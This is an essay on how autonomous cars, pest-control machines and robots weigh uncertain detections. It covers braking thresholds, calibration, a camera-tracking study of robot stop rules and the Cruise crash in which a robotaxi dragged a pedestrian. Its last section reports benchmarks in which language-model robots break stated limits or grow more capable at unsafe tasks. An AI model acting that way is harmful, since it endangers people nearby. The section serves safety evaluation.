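Suppose braking for a cat has a 50 per cent chance of saving it and a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. Programming a car to brake then implies that saving the cat is worth at least one 50,000th as much as preventing a serious injury, while programming it to drive on implies that saving the cat is worth less than that.

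Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Most people would agree when the choice is between a dog and a child. Read strictly, though, the rule would forbid braking hard for any animal that posed no danger to the car, because hard braking always carries some risk. The commission probably did not intend this, since it was writing about hazards that a car can no longer avoid. Large animals such as moose raise less of a conflict, because hitting one can kill the people in the car.

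The philosopher Peter Singer argues that equal suffering matters equally, whatever species feels it. He accepts that a being with plans for its future can lose more by dying, so his argument does not make a cat's death as bad as a child's. But it does mean that V cannot be zero, and that a hedgehog's pain counts even if nobody finds the body. Choosing V is hard because nobody knows how to compare a hedgehog's injuries with a one in a million chance of a broken neck, yet an engineer has to put some value in the software.

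A third approach values animals for what they mean to people, as pets, as members of a rare species or as property. This is closest to what existing machines do. The law protects eagles, and companies risk prosecution for killing them, so IdentiFlight's operators count a shutdown for a raven as an error even though it may spare the raven. The approach also fits the reaction to KitKat. His death led a city supervisor to call for robotaxi reform, KQED reported, while the 12 cats in the cooler went unnoticed. The weakness of this approach is that an animal's protection depends on whether somebody cares about it.

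Riggs says that a self-driving car "isn't making an ethical decision" when it picks the path least likely to end in a collision. That is true of the car, but its developers decide which collisions count and how much risk is acceptable to avoid them. The passengers and the driver behind have no say in those decisions. Mitra wants companies to be more open about the objectives they set, and wants the public to discuss them.

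Lawmakers can solve some of these problems, but their rules are not always consistent. German law forbids injuring or killing hedgehogs, yet it allows robot mowers to run all night because the rules on garden machines are about noise.

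## Choosing what to do when the machine is unsure

A car's software is rarely certain about what is ahead. It may give a shape in the road a 2 per cent chance of being a person, but the car still has to brake or drive on. The better choice depends on both that probability and how much harm each mistake would do.

### When to brake and when to fire

Let p be the probability that the shape is a person, C_stop the cost of a needless stop, and C_miss the cost of driving on when a person is there. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_stop, and driving on has an expected cost of pC_miss. Braking is therefore the better choice when

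pC_miss > (1 − p)C_stop, or p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that a shape is a person exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore brake for the shape in the road, even though the stop will be needless 49 times out of 50. For shapes right at the threshold, the designers accept 1,000 needless stops for every person they protect.

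The formula assumes that braking always prevents the harm and that a needless stop is equally bad everywhere. With a lorry close behind on a motorway, C_stop might be 100 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent.

A machine whose action does harm needs the opposite default. Suppose a pest-killing machine gains a benefit B by killing a pest and does harm H if its target turns out to be a person. If q is the probability that the target is a pest, firing makes sense only when

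qB > (1 − q)H, or q > H / (H + B)

If H is 1,000 times B, q must exceed 99.9 per cent before the machine fires. A machine that is 99 per cent sure should hold its fire, because one in a hundred such shots could hit a person. The formula treats every wrong target as a person, so it is stricter than necessary where most mistakes would hit objects such as tumbleweeds. People who think no machine should ever select a human target would reject any finite value of H.

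### Whether 10 per cent means 10 per cent

Both rules work only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its percentages match how often it is right. If it gives each of 1,000 things a 10 per cent chance of being a person, about 100 of them should be people.

Neural networks often fail this test. Training raises the score of the correct label and lowers the others, and this can continue until the network is far more confident than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a network gives certain shapes a 0.01 per cent chance of being a person, when 0.5 per cent of them are people. The car will drive on, although the true probability is five times the braking threshold of 0.1 per cent.

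A common correction is to divide the network's raw scores by a fixed number before converting them into percentages. Engineers choose the number that makes the percentages best fit labelled examples not used in training. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top label 67 per cent, but dividing them by 2 first lowers that to 51 per cent. This makes the software less confident but no better at recognising anything. If it gives a crouching girl and a bag of rubbish identical scores, the correction leaves them identical.

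The correction also depends on where the engineers collected their examples. Crouching children are far more common outside a school than on ordinary streets, so percentages that are accurate in one place will be wrong in the other unless the software allows for the difference.

Checking percentages near these thresholds takes a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the shapes a car ignores are people, engineers would need to check about 3,000 such shapes and find no people. Checking a 99.9 per cent threshold for firing would take about as many shots without a mistake. Felixer fired only about a tenth of that number in its 30-month trial, too few to confirm such a threshold even if every shot had been correct.

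### Stopping rules for a robot with a camera

*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) measured how errors in tracking people with a camera affect a robot's decision to stop. Taiwo and Ekechi used public videos of pedestrians from two fixed, raised cameras, one for each of two scenes, Zara01 and Hotel. Other researchers had already marked each person's position on the ground by hand. Taiwo and Ekechi placed imaginary stationary robots on a one-metre grid, 99 in Zara01 and 78 in Hotel. Each robot was a disc with a radius of 30 centimetres, and the correct decision was to stop whenever a person came within half a metre of its edge.

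The software detected people in the video, estimated their positions on the ground and smoothed the estimates over time. The simplest rule stopped a robot when the estimated distance to a person was below half a metre. This rule missed 56.7 per cent of the dangerous moments in Zara01 and 77.5 per cent in Hotel, counting each person-robot pair separately.

A stricter rule ignored depth, which a single camera estimates poorly, and used only the sideways distance across the camera's view. Sideways distance can never be greater than the true distance, so with accurate positions this rule cannot miss anyone. But it also stops the robot for people far in front of it or behind it. The true danger zone is a disc of radius r, while the rule covers a strip 2r wide and as long as the scene's depth, D. If people are spread evenly over the strip, the share of stops that are justified is

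πr² / (2rD) = πr / (2D)

Here r is 0.8 metres, the robot's radius plus the half-metre limit. In a scene 6 metres deep, only about 21 per cent of stops would be justified. In Zara01, with accurate positions, the measured share was 18.8 per cent.

A third rule used the full distance but subtracted a safety margin of two standard deviations, a measure of how uncertain the position estimate was. The table shows what happened when a robot stopped if any person triggered it:

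| Rule | Zara01: dangers missed | Zara01: time stopped needlessly | Hotel: dangers missed | Hotel: time stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distance | 40.6% | 1.1% | 71.4% | 1.1% |
| Sideways distance only | 13.0% | 20.6% | 51.2% | 14.6% |
| Full distance minus margin | 15.1% | 11.7% | 46.7% | 14.0% |

These miss rates are lower than the earlier ones partly because a robot that missed one person sometimes stopped for another. The 20.6 per cent covers all the robot positions in Zara01, and some positions were probably much worse than others.

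The safety margin is a practical version of the braking threshold. If the position errors followed a bell curve, a margin of two standard deviations would stop the robot whenever there was at least a 2.3 per cent chance that the person was inside the limit. A threshold of 0.1 per cent would need a margin of about 3.1 standard deviations, which would cause even more needless stops. The margin worked well only with good position estimates. With the worst of the three methods that Taiwo and Ekechi tried, it multiplied the rate of needless stops by 2.4 to 3.3.

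A margin cannot protect a person the software never detects, because there is no estimate to widen. The detector found only 43 per cent of the people in Zara01 and 26 per cent in Hotel, and the robots carried on when it found nobody. Under the simplest rule, cases where it found nobody accounted for 33 of the 56.7 percentage points of missed danger in Zara01 and 64.2 of the 77.5 in Hotel.

A real robot could do better, since its camera would be closer to the ground and this detector had not been trained for views from above. It could also do worse, because the simulated robots never moved and the team matched each detection to the right person using hand-marked positions, which a real robot would not have. The results come from only two scenes, so they are better evidence of how the rules compare than of how often any particular robot would endanger someone.

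### The Cruise crash

Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot arm that stops after pinning someone against a conveyor keeps them pinned, and a stranded car can block an ambulance. Designers therefore often programme driverless cars to pull over after a problem and stop out of the way of traffic. The industry calls such a stable stop a "minimal risk condition". In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, tried to pull over in this way while a woman was trapped underneath it.

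The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At about 9:29 pm the woman was crossing a road against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's software then tracked her only intermittently, but it detected something in the road and braked a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph. The car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

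The software then had to determine what kind of collision had occurred. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that this part of the software relied on detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software wrongly concluded that she was at the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

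The car started moving again after a twentieth of a second. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, until the software detected that the wheels were turning abnormally and stopped the car. She was injured but survived, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*.

Better classification would probably not have prevented the dragging. After a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so losing the label "pedestrian" did not change its response, according to Exponent's report. The software had her location wrong, and the lack of a camera under the car does not fully explain that error, because her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

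Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that after the impact the Cruise car should not have moved until it had established where everyone nearby was, including anyone underneath it. He suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. A short wait would have let them intervene. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, a one-second pause before hard braking wasted time.

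Driving off after hitting someone can do great harm, so the stricter of the two thresholds should apply. The software would have had to be nearly certain that nobody was under the car or close to its wheels before the car moved. The woman was still in danger after the final stop because a tyre was resting on at least one of her legs. Firefighters and other emergency crews asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

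It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Koopman adds that the car had accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way when it arrived. He also warns readers to assume the reports, which Cruise commissioned, show the company in the best possible light.

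### What each remedy can fix

Designers have several ways to reduce the harm from uncertain labels, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it can fix | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several types of sensor | One sensor's weakness, such as a camera's in the dark | Something hides the person from all of them, or the software ignores the sensor that is right |
| Abstention | Confident action on a doubtful label | The classifier registers no doubt, or the machine has no safe default response |
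| Human confirmation | Mistakes that a person can spot in time | Emergencies, and errors by the reviewers |
| Slower speed | Late detection and violent impacts | The machine never detects the person, or going slowly creates a hazard of its own |
| Less force | Injuries after the other safeguards have failed | The task needs strength, or involves blades, heat or poison |

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how many errors it shares with the first. Suppose each of two sensors misses 5 per cent of people. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person 0.25 per cent of the time. But if 2 per cent of people are behind a parked van that blocks both sensors, the rate is about 2.1 per cent, roughly eight times as high. Fog, a dirty windscreen or training two classifiers on the same pictures can have a similar effect. In the Cruise crash, the sensors made different errors.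 A camera had the woman's legs in view when the lasers did not, but the software failed to use what the camera had recorded.

Abstention needs no extra hardware, but it depends on how well the classifier measures its own uncertainty, which the thermal-video models did poorly. A machine that abstains must still decide what to do next. The starfish robot can leave a doubtful target for later, but a car approaching a doubtful shape at 30 mph cannot put off the decision.

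Human confirmation works only when there is time to wait for it. It would have suited the Cruise car after the car stopped, but not in the quarter of a second before the impact. The reviewers also need enough information. The first video the car sent to Cruise's remote staff lasted three seconds and showed only the collision, so the staff needed the live pictures and sound to discover that the car was moving again.

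Slowing down is a middle option between stopping and carrying on. Suppose that slowing costs a tenth as much as a needless stop and prevents 80 per cent of the expected harm. With the earlier costs of 1 and 1,000, the car should slow down when the probability of a person exceeds about 0.01 per cent and stop when it exceeds about 0.45 per cent. It would then stop less often than under the original 0.1 per cent rule, but start taking care at a much lower probability. Slow movement can still cause harm, though, as the car that dragged the woman never exceeded 7.7 mph while doing so.

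How much harm a moving machine can do depends heavily on its kinetic energy, ½mv². A 30-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has about 34 joules. A 1,700-kilogram car at 7.7 mph has about 10,000, some 300 times as much. Fewer needless stops are worth making when a machine is lighter or weaker. If a collision with a light robot is only 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the braking threshold rises from 0.1 to nearly 5 per cent. The delivery robot would still brake for the crouching girl, whom it scored at 30 per cent.

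### Robots directed by language models

A fixed threshold does not account for what a person near the machine is doing. Some newer robots use language models that can interpret a scene and an instruction together, so in principle they could judge danger from the context. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring boiling water, where the robot's movement is the same whether the water goes into a mug or over a child's hand.

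*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced a set of tests called ASIMOV to measure this kind of judgement. The researchers started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices and had AI models add hazards, such as a small child next to the robot. In one case, a recycling robot is told to ignore a watching child and crush the rubbish, and the model has to decide whether the instruction is undesirable. With the best set of written rules in its prompt, a model agreed with the human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time.

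Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based a second version of the test on American hospital records of injuries. From written descriptions, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action would make the injury more or less likely, with a best score of 74 per cent.

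The models' accuracy also fell when they had to identify dangers in video, by 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less. Its estimates of the last moment when a robot could still prevent the injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at the speed used in the factory distance formula covers 1.2 metres in that time.

The models were worst at applying a robot's own limits to what was in a picture. In one task, for example, the model was told that the robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms and had to point to the objects the robot could safely pick up. Across such tasks, the models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for robots that need quick answers from an onboard computer.

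Letting the models reason for longer reduced these violations. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on just 200 examples to list every object and check each one against the rule before answering. It broke the rules less often than any of the others. But they cite earlier work showing that longer reasoning can make models more confident in wrong answers, so an engineer would still have to check how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

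These scores do not show how often a robot would hurt someone, because the researchers chose unusual dangers, most of the pictures and videos were artificial, and the models answered questions without controlling a robot. The models are also more than a year old. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, reports significant gains in detecting people nearby. It also says the new model halts a humanoid robot when somebody is close and resumes work once the area is clear, though this is the company's account of its own product. At the same time, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another version of the tests, ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers how a model resolves uncertainty.

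Making a robot more skilful can make it more dangerous. *HazardArena* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Each test paired a safe scene with an unsafe one that had the same layout and required the same movement. Further training on safe tasks alone made the models better at handling objects but did not teach them when to refuse, so they also became better at carrying out the unsafe versions. The researchers call this "hazard amplification".

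Barez concludes that safety should not depend on the model's judgement. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. Both would help when a heavy arm swings near someone's face. But the zones have to move with the people, so the robot still needs sensors that can find them. The brake also has to leave the arm in a safe position, because an arm that freezes while tilting a kettle will go on pouring.
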